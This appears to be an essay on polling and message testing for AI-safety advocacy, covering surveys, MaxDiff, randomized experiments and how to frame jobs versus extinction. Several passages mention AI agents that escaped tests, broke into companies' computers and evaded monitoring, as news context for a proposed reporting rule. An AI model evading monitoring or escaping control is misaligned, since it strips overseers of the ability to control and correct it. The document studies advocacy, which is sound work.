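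Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked directly about the abstract risk. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", though the word "potentially" makes it easy to express concern. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults earlier that month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

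Pollsters ask less about concentration of power. The closest question comes from CBS News (2026), which asked in May what AI companies are trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. In that poll, 78% said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", the same share that said they were trying to "replace human workers with AI". People can hold this belief about motives without being worried, since they may think the same of banks and supermarkets.

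Support for rules is already very high. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That result is more informative than the finding that 91% called guardrails important, because the question mentioned a drawback. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, went further by showing 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asking which they preferred. People were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal when it put safety first than when it put innovation first. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest, while in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

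Support is much less certain when a question gets specific. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), registered voters split 51% to 49% on whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules either. A campaign for an AI treaty therefore still has to win the public support in the United States that safety standards mostly already have.

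Poll results on the pace of AI development depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults told the polling centre AP-NORC in late September that AI was developing too quickly. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The two pollsters used different samples and different questions, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that people became less worried over the summer. Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. In the same month, CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A group that wants a ban could accurately quote the Quinnipiac poll, and an AI company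 could accurately quote the CBS News poll.

The word "priority" causes similar confusion. Eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. In the Fox News poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Neither question compared AI with other issues. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick the top five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In early October, 21% included AI and 61% included inflation and the cost of living.

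That 21% was still three times the 7% who had included AI in December 2025. The share was 11% in August and 16% in September. Over the same ten months, the share of respondents who wanted more regulation of AI rose by only six points, to 66%. In Navigator's surveys, AI's salience therefore rose more than twice as much as support for more regulation.

None of these polls measures action, but some suggest why people might not act. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* and the May results. AP-NORC found that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. Psychologists use *efficacy* to mean the belief that an action would reduce a threat and that one can take it. Voters who worry about AI but lack that belief have little reason to act.

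Most campaigns on rules for frontier AI therefore have the most room to increase salience and action. A campaign for independent safety standards can add at most 14 points of support, while 79% of Americans leave AI out of their top five issues, though salience may still be hard to raise. Most Americans are already "concerned about AI," so a campaign that spends its budget on raising general concern has little to gain. Concern about a particular risk can still grow, especially if most people think first of misuse.

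### Three ways to test a message

Dial groups are good for finding ideas. A campaign shows a draft video to perhaps thirty people, who each turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The researcher then plots the average rating over the course of the video. Suppose the rating drops when the narrator says "superintelligence" and recovers at "companies should have to report it". In the discussion afterwards, the researcher can ask why, and may learn that "superintelligence" made people think of films.

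Thirty people can't represent a district, and a test on them alone has no comparison group. People may also like a message that doesn't change their opinions. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that focus groups can offer useful insights but may not reliably reveal which message persuades.

MaxDiff is a survey method for ranking messages. A respondent sees perhaps four messages out of twelve, picks the most and least compelling, and repeats this with other sets of four. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people see a message 400 times and pick it 180 times as most compelling and 60 times as least compelling, it scores (180 − 60)/400 = 0.30.

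A MaxDiff score measures a message's appeal relative to the others tested, so a message can score high without being effective. In the usual statistical model, each message *i* has an appeal uᵢ, and the probability that people pick it as the best of a set is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all messages in the set. Adding the same amount to every message's appeal multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same number, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Twelve excellent messages and twelve useless ones can therefore produce identical results. MaxDiff is a cheap way to cut twelve drafts to three, but it can't show whether any of the three changes anyone's mind.

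To measure a message's effect, a campaign needs a randomized survey experiment with a control group. Software randomly assigns each participant to a message or a placebo. In the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the placebo was a public service video on an unrelated subject, such as texting while driving. Both groups then answer the same questions. Since assignment is random, the groups' average answers should differ only because of the message, so the difference estimates its effect. Alarming news in the week of the test affects both groups and cancels out.

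The survey questions should match the campaign's goal. If the campaign wants AI to become a higher priority, participants should choose their top five issues after the video rather than rate their concern. If it wants action, the survey can offer a button for writing to a representative and record who uses it. The campaign should also choose its main outcome before looking at the data. Testing five messages on four outcomes makes twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant even if no message has any effect.

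### "Did this make you more concerned?"

Many campaigners skip the control group and ask people directly whether a text changed their minds. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a pilot that did this with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives and 80 recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person read one of four short texts, which covered experts' warnings, AI systems that take their goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a fictional gradual loss of control. Wilson then asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. After an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned, and Wilson concluded that concern is "highly tractable".

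The pilot can't support that conclusion. Participants could answer "less concerned", "no change", or "slightly", "moderately" or "much more concerned", so three of the five options counted as success. Someone clicking at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson also scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned" and reported an average of 1.50, compared with the 1.0 that random clicking would give. Participants could also easily guess the hoped-for answer, and a fifth of them knew the person who ran the survey.

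The fictional story had the highest average (1.88) and the text on literal goals the lowest (1.24). Wilson found no significant difference between the four texts (p = 0.179). The story may well be the best of them, but this pilot is only weak evidence of that.

The question would have been flawed even with a balanced answer scale. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people who are asked how much their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead, which they call response substitution. Someone who has feared AI for years may tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "I'm very concerned".

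Their clearest example is Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague accused of sexual harassment. When Graham and Coppock asked directly, 87% of Democrats said that the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said that it made no difference. They also randomly assigned other people to read a profile of Cornish with or without the accusation, then asked how likely they were to support him. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats (0.02 points on a seven-point scale), presumably because few would have voted for him anyway. It cut support among Republicans by two points, even though most Republicans who were asked directly had said that it made no difference.

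*Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports that the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 such comparisons, so Cornish was not an unusual case.

A control group may be impossible if everyone has already seen the news or the advert. For such cases, Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their current opinion, then asking how they would have answered if they hadn't known about it. This two-step format got the direction of the effect wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said that a new COVID variant had made them more concerned when the survey asked directly, compared with 17% in the two-step version. People still have to guess at an opinion they never held, so a campaign that can assign its messages at random doesn't need either format.

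Wilson could easily have improved the pilot by adding a fifth group that read something unrelated, and by asking everyone "How concerned are you about catastrophic risks from AI?" The pilot would also have needed many more people.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a share p of the control group gives the answer that the campaign wants, and the message raises that share by d. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups, meaning its typical size from chance alone, is about √(2p(1−p)/n). Researchers usually call a result significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the experiment is to pass that threshold in 80% of attempts, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

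n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

At p = 0.5 and a difference of three percentage points (d = 0.03), each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 people. The table also shows the cost of recruiting one message group and one control group at $2.50 per person, a price Hewitt and colleagues assume based on what practitioners told them.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Cost of two groups |
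|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $2,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $7,900 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | $21,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $196,000 |

An experiment with 100 participants, split into two groups of 50, would reliably detect only differences of at least about 28 percentage points. Hardly any three-minute text has an effect that large.

A campaign can save money by testing several messages against one control group. It also needs fewer people when the share giving an answer is far from 50%, because those answers vary less. About 21% of people put AI in their top five, so a test on salience needs about 2,890 people per group to detect a three-point difference. The campaign can also ask about age, party and political views before the video and adjust for them in the analysis. If those answers predict half of the variation in the outcome, the test needs half as many people.

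### What 617 campaign adverts achieved

A campaigner needs to know roughly how large an effect to expect before choosing a row of that table. The best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who analysed data from Swayable, a company that tests adverts for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. They included every test of a video about a candidate that Swayable ran for the 2018 and 2020 elections, which came to 146 experiments, 617 adverts and more than 500,000 participants. Campaigns couldn't withhold poor results, so these averages are more trustworthy than those in published studies, which often leave out disappointing results.

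In 2018, the average advert moved people's stated likelihood of voting for the candidate by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Most tests had only about 350 to 720 viewers per advert. By the formula above, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect with groups of that size is roughly 7 to 11 points in a yes-or-no answer. Swayable's finer scale and the adjustment for background questions help somewhat, but effects of about 1 or 2 points become clear only when researchers pool hundreds of tests.

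The adverts' true effects also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018 (the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*) and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two groups of 2020 races. That is about half of the average effect, so an advert that works 50% better than average is not unusual.

Almost nobody could have picked those adverts in advance. Research assistants rated each video on features that academics and consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, anger, new facts, testimonials and the kind of person speaking. Only one of 39 checks on whether a feature predicted success across elections gave a consistent result. "Pushy" adverts made people like the candidate more in both groups of 2020 races, but didn't reliably win more votes. The assistants also hardly agreed on which adverts were pushy. Within a single group of races,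 the main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on voting. But the features that helped in 2018 mostly didn't help in 2020, so a campaigner planning for 2027 can't rely on them.

It is uncertain how well any of this transfers to AI risk. The archive excludes adverts about issues, and all its adverts favoured Democrats. Effects were smallest in the presidential race, where voters already had firm opinions about both candidates. Most people know much less about loss of control than they knew about Donald Trump, which is a reason to hope for larger effects. But viewers who come to like a candidate know they can vote for him, while people newly worried about AI have no obvious next step.

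A single test will rarely identify the best of several similar messages. Suppose five messages have true effects that differ by a standard deviation of half a point, and a campaign shows each to 1,570 people. Chance would then account for about 86% of the variation between their measured results. The message with the highest score is still the best choice, but its true effect is probably much closer to the average than its score suggests. It makes more sense to test messages that differ in substance, such as one on agents that evade monitoring and one on the companies' secrecy, than five wordings of the same sentence.

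Testing can still be worth the money for a large campaign. Hewitt and colleagues simulated candidates' media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million and found it worthwhile to spend about 10–13% of the budget on producing and testing alternative adverts. A group with $30,000 would do better to test cheap written messages once and spend the rest on reaching people.

Adverts also have much smaller effects on television, where people look at their phones or leave the room, than in surveys. Hewitt and colleagues divide survey effects by about 100 in their simulations. On that rough estimate, an effect of three percentage points in a survey would become 0.03 points in the field, or 300 people in every million.

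### When the effect wears off

Participants in these experiments answer within minutes of watching, but the legislator may vote six months later. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections was zero. They did find an effect when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and the result was measured immediately, but it later faded. They suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money in primaries and ballot measures. Voters there can't simply follow their party, and for now many people can't do so on AI either.

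To measure how much a message's effect fades, a campaign has to survey the same participants again some weeks later, without reminding them of the message. This gets expensive quickly. If a three-point effect halves within a month, detecting the remainder takes about 17,400 people per group, and some of the original participants will have dropped out. A smaller campaign can realistically check only whether a large effect lasts. It would have to start with about 2,240 people per group to have 1,570 left after 30% drop out.

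Because the effects of messages fade, campaigns have reason to advertise shortly before a decision, or to get something longer-lasting from viewers while they are concerned, such as a sign-up. If a viewer signs up to call her representative, the campaign can remind her in the week of the vote, when she may have forgotten the video.

Opponents of stricter rules will also predictably argue that such rules would let China win, since most Americans in the September CBS News survey thought that the US must develop AI faster than China. A message that does well unopposed may fail against this argument, particularly among people who had hardly thought about AI before the survey and hold their new opinion weakly.

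The campaign can test whether a message still works after opponents reply by writing the strongest version of their argument and showing it to two groups, one that has already seen the campaign's message and one that has seen a placebo. The difference between the groups' responses is the effect that remains after the reply. A message that gains four points unopposed but nothing after the reply is less useful than one that gains two points either way, but a test without the reply would favor the first message.

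### Telling a campaign's effect from the news

Between August and October 2026, the share of Americans who put AI in their top five issues rose from 11% to 21%. AI agents that broke out of their tests were in the news for much of that time, so the share would have risen as much if nobody had watched any group's adverts. Any group that advertised in those weeks could still show its donors that the share nearly doubled during its campaign.

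A before-and-after comparison is nearly useless while opinion is moving this fast. The most reliable way to find out what would have happened without the campaign is to randomly exclude some places or people from it. The campaign could pair districts with similar incomes, voting records and earlier poll results, then toss a coin to decide which district in each pair sees the advertising. A pollster would then ask the same question in both districts on the same days.

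Suppose salience rises from 11% to 23% in the districts with adverts and from 11% to 21% in the others. The campaign's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points, and the other 10 points would have happened without the adverts. With 1,000 interviews in each group of districts before and after the campaign, the estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

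More interviews reduce that error only up to a point, because people in the same district share local news. With a single pair, a quarrel over a new data centre in one of the two districts could produce the entire difference. Twenty pairs with 100 interviews each are more convincing than two pairs with 1,000 each. A cheaper option for a campaign that works by post or telephone is to draw households from a list at random, contact half of them, and later survey both halves without mentioning the campaign.

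Some groups will refuse to leave any region out because they think the matter is too urgent. They can still randomize the order in which regions get the campaign. If the campaign works, salience should rise faster in each region after the adverts start there, and a national news story is unlikely to follow the same schedule. Comparing the campaign's regions with others that look similar is a weaker substitute, because the organizers probably chose their regions for reasons that could also affect salience.

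Whatever the design, the question has to stay the same from the first survey to the last. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) points out that repeating a question detects change much better than asking people whether they have changed. In the series he was discussing, the pollster had switched from telephone to online interviews, which made even the repeated question hard to interpret. He also admits that keeping the old wording can conflict with asking the best question. A campaign that finds a better wording halfway through can continue the old series by asking each version to half of its sample.

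It helps to start from a question that a national pollster already asks regularly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for instance, asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The wording is neutral, and a campaign that copies it exactly can compare results from its districts with the national figures at no extra cost.

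## Choosing which harm to speak of first

The campaign for the 72-hour reporting rule could open its advert with a payroll clerk whose employer has replaced her with software, or with a warning that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. In either case, it would then demand that companies be required to tell a regulator when their AI agents evade monitoring.

Some campaigners prefer to speak first of immediate harms. They argue that people act on these harms because they can picture them, and that the laws won this way can also reduce abstract risks. Others would start with the abstract risks, because they think a group should say what it is really afraid of. People who support the group for another reason may settle for a law that doesn't address that fear.

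### The ranking that put extinction last

The best-known evidence for starting with proximate harms is a ranking of messages that Trippenbach and colleagues published in November 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction and comparable catastrophes).

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared the messages in a MaxDiff survey. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages. That makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message.

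Messages about jobs scored highest. The three about children also did well and had very similar scores, which suggests that exact wording matters less on that theme. Messages about weapons had modest appeal. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

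Each message was shown thousands of times, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between jobs and extinction. The wording could still matter, because only three sentences represented each theme. One of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average rises to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better sentences about extinction might have scored higher too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than how a message presented it.

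They give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI systems rapidly improving themselves feels unrealistic. People also engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The first reason fits badly with one of their own examples. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the Second World War. But if reminders of death make people dismiss a message, the film should have failed no matter how familiar bombs were. Its success suggests that the bigger problem with extinction messages is that people have nothing familiar to connect them to. That problem is easier to fix, since news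 events can supply the connection.

### What the ranking can't show

MaxDiff scores are only relative, so extinction could come last and still change people's minds. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only judged which messages were compelling. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about the payroll clerk might therefore persuade a viewer to take an evening course rather than contact a representative.

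People are also poor judges of what would motivate them. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said that polite messages would motivate them to join climate action. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested this with Extinction Rebellion UK by showing Facebook adverts to more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Adverts that urgently told people to come to local climate events did better than adverts that politely invited them. The trial compared tones rather than harms, but it is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on what people say would move them.

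The AI ranking also tested a strategy that its authors already favoured. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose five-country survey in June 2025 had pointed to jobs and relationships as promising themes. But they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings don't work on others.

The fieldwork also took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into companies' computers. In October 2025, a campaigner had to describe loss of control as a future risk, but now she can start with an incident from July. None of the six themes covers this kind of message, since an agent evading its monitoring is a different harm from job loss or human extinction. The low score for existential risk is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a message about loss of control that begins with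 a real incident.

Jobs remain at least as good a subject as before. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, and more than half expected widespread unemployment (Euronews, May 2026).

A message's theme is also hard to separate from its vividness. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested short stories about AI harms on members of the public. The most compelling story had one identifiable victim, harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story about a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. The result is only suggestive, because the participants came from the recruitment site Prolific and the researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in 2023. But it indicates that a harm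 can hold people's attention before it has happened, and that jobs and children may have an advantage partly because they are easy to picture.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics of extinction messages worry mainly that every headline about superintelligence distracts people from harms that already exist, such as biased hiring software. They are less concerned about whether the messages work.

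In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

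This experiment is better evidence about the effect of extinction messages than the MaxDiff ranking, because it assigned messages to readers at random. Its results contradict the idea that most people ignore such messages. They also mean that a campaign can mention extinction without making its audience care less about harms to jobs or children.

A survey respondent can be "very concerned" about two harms at once, but a minister with one slot for a technology bill has to choose, and so does a newspaper editor with one front page. The critics' worry about distraction is at least partly about those choices, which survey experiments on the public don't measure.

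### From concern to action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tried to measure action directly. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who do anything about it. The group planned to randomly assign people to read about different AI harms, then record whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group.

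The study that followed involved 3,467 British adults, more than a quarter of whom signed a real petition for AI regulation. On Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. However, the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that people in the organisation's research were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare. The harm that worries people most may therefore not be the one most likely to make them act.

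This result is evidence against opening with extinction, at least in Britain, and against treating jobs as the obvious alternative. But an index score doesn't show how many extra signatures a message produced. If Social Change Lab kept to the eight groups in its proposal, each had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points in signing. The order of neighbouring themes would then be uncertain, even if the gap between the top and the bottom is real.

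### A gloomy message about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how people respond to a politician's statement about automation and jobs. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning each to one of four groups. One group read a pessimistic statement by a fictitious politician, who said that AI and automation would worsen working conditions and reduce the number of jobs, and promised policies to protect workers. Another read an optimistic statement, a third read a balanced one, and the control group read nothing.

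Even in the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. But it had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition, whether the petition was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced.

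The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. That conclusion is too broad for a campaign that wants to warn people, because the pessimistic statement, which most resembles such a campaign's message, did not change willingness to sign.

The statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI, which may be part of the explanation. They moved towards the majority view, while people who were already worried had little room to move. The statement also ended with a politician's promise to deal with the problem, which may have made a petition seem less necessary. An advert that says nobody is dealing with it could have a different effect.

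The experiment also shows that many people who say they would sign a petition don't. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did when given a link to Change.org at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement led to more signatures.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which might have hidden a small effect. Still, the result fits the other evidence that persuasive effects fade.

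### What the FrameWorks experiments add

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a study design closer to what a campaign needs. The institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned some to read a short message for at least 30 seconds and others to read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on policy, the importance of the issue and whether they thought government, companies or society could fix it.

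All the messages were about bias in AI, such as the harm that biased systems do to black and low-income communities, so the experiments can't show whether a campaign should begin with bias, jobs or extinction. The surveys also took place well before the results were published, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

The questions about concern and efficacy are still worth copying, because a message could make people worry about AI while convincing them that no government could control it. Extinction messages seem particularly likely to do this, and a campaign that measured only concern would miss the problem.

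FrameWorks Institute also ran a pilot with 250 people on how to define AI. Beforehand, some participants described AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions described it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and made people focus less on consciousness. Based on this finding, a campaign about loss of control can explain early on that an AI agent doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone to evade its monitoring. But the campaign shouldn't adopt the definitions unchanged, because someone who thinks of AI as pattern-finding software may struggle to see how it could copy itself to another computer.

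### An hour with people who chose to come

Extinction messages may work better when people have time to hear the whole argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk to about 180 people at Harvard University, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

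*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

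Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. With so few experts, this could easily be chance, though people who already knew the counterarguments may also have found the talk less persuasive.

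People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical voters. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll. The event also had no control group, and people may have felt they should give higher answers to a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge these limits.

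The survey suggests that an hour of plain talk about extinction need not drive away interested newcomers, even when someone raises objections. That is useful if the campaign wants to recruit volunteers, but it is weak evidence of what a stranger would do after seeing a thirty-second advert.

### The case for saying it plainly

Staff at MIRI and ControlAI think advocates should openly say that AI could lead to human extinction. In the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a senator will find it easier to treat extinction as a serious and sensible worry if the advocate does so without sounding embarrassed.

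Their case also rests on what a campaign wins if it succeeds. Suppose the advert about the payroll clerk works, and Congress taxes companies that replace workers with software and funds retraining. Legislators can say they have acted on AI, and most of the campaign's supporters are satisfied. But the law doesn't require developers to report an agent that evades its monitoring, so the campaign has used up public attention without addressing the risk it was founded to reduce.

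Some evidence supports this worry. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to favour taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, in which direct exposure to generative AI made people more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. It did not make them feel more at risk. People who come to AI through work may well want a stronger welfare state rather than limits on what developers can build.

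But every statement in the three-country experiment, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, and the pessimistic one didn't steer people strongly towards any particular law. So the evidence doesn't show that a message about jobs reliably produces the wrong remedy. A campaign has some room to propose its own remedy, as long as it does so in the same advert.

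A campaign that hides its main concern could also lose people's trust. If a group talks about children in public and extinction in its funding applications, a journalist can easily report the discrepancy. Parents who signed its petition may then feel used, and opponents can dismiss its next warning as another pretext. It is unclear how much trust the group would lose, but it could estimate this by showing people the same message about children, telling half of them that its main worry is extinction, and asking them all how much they trust the group.

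A group that cares about several harms can start with jobs without being deceptive, because jobs may be the concern its audience knows best, just as a doctor might begin with a patient's cough before mentioning his blood pressure. It becomes deceptive if the group denies its other concerns or hides the real purpose of a law it asks for. A reasonable test is whether the group would be comfortable if every viewer read its strategy document.

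Candour also requires speakers to say how uncertain they are. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. Soares and Yudkowsky can title their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they believe it. A campaigner who thinks the chance is one in ten would be exaggerating if she repeated that title. She could say "I think there's about a one in ten chance that this ends in catastrophe, and I wouldn't board a plane with those odds", which is candid and still alarming.

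The support ControlAI has won from lawmakers is the best practical evidence for candour, since it shows that some politicians can talk openly about extinction and keep their careers. But it doesn't show that a milder message would have won fewer supporters. Lawmakers should also be more receptive to this message than the public, because they have time for a briefing, can ask questions, and have to consider unlikely disasters as part of their job.

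### Does worry about jobs carry over to loss of control?

Trippenbach and colleagues expect that mobilising people around everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue, and that this will create demand for structural measures against its larger risks. The strategy depends on that demand emerging, which their ranking doesn't test.

The step could work without anyone changing their mind about loss of control. Since most Americans already support independent safety standards, a campaign for them mainly has to convince legislators that voters care about AI. A voter who puts AI among her top five issues because she worries about her son's job gives legislators a reason to pass an AI bill. If the only bill ready for a vote contains the 72-hour rule, her worry may help pass it.

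Legislators can choose which worry to answer, and they will usually prefer the least demanding response that satisfies voters. Social Change Lab points out in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that earlier fights over AI have remained disconnected. Activists got cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but these campaigns stayed local and addressed specific harms rather than systemic risks. The climate movement, by contrast, eventually joined scattered local concerns into a global demand.

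None of the experiments above directly shows that concern about jobs carries over to loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding is about the reverse, whether talk of catastrophe affects concern about present harms. In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic statement made people mention job losses, the harm it described, more often. For now, it's safer to assume that a message about jobs mostly raises concern about jobs.

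The campaign for the 72-hour rule could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would watch an unrelated video, another would watch a video about the payroll clerk, and a third would watch a video about an agent that evaded its monitoring. The fourth would watch a video that starts with the clerk and connects her story to the agent, perhaps by saying that her employer put the same kind of agent in charge of its payroll. Everyone would then say how concerned they are about loss of control and choose whether Congress should pass a retraining programme or the reporting rule if it has time for only one.

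If people who saw only the clerk become more concerned about loss of control than the placebo group, the concern has carried over. If they also become more likely to choose retraining, the people who favour candour are right that the clerk leads people to the wrong remedy. A test large enough to detect a five-point difference would cost around $15,700, which is little compared with the cost of a year of campaigning for the wrong law.

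### Starting from the remedy

Until someone runs such a test, the campaign can reduce the risk by choosing a proximate harm that calls for the same remedy as the abstract one. Retraining helps the payroll clerk but does nothing about agents that evade monitoring. By contrast, a law requiring developers to test chatbots for harm to children before release would put in place testers, legal powers and reporting systems that a later law could extend to more dangerous behaviour. New tests would be needed, because a test for harmful conversations can't detect an agent that copies itself, but a regulator with authority over the companies would already exist.

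Autonomous weapons are another possible bridge. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 75% of Americans polled by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. This is already a demand for human control, and people can understand it without hearing about superintelligence. In the MaxDiff ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, whom a campaign in Congress particularly needs to reach, but a message about drones might not appeal to the same people. In the same poll, 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance, so surveillance could be a similar bridge to concentration of power.

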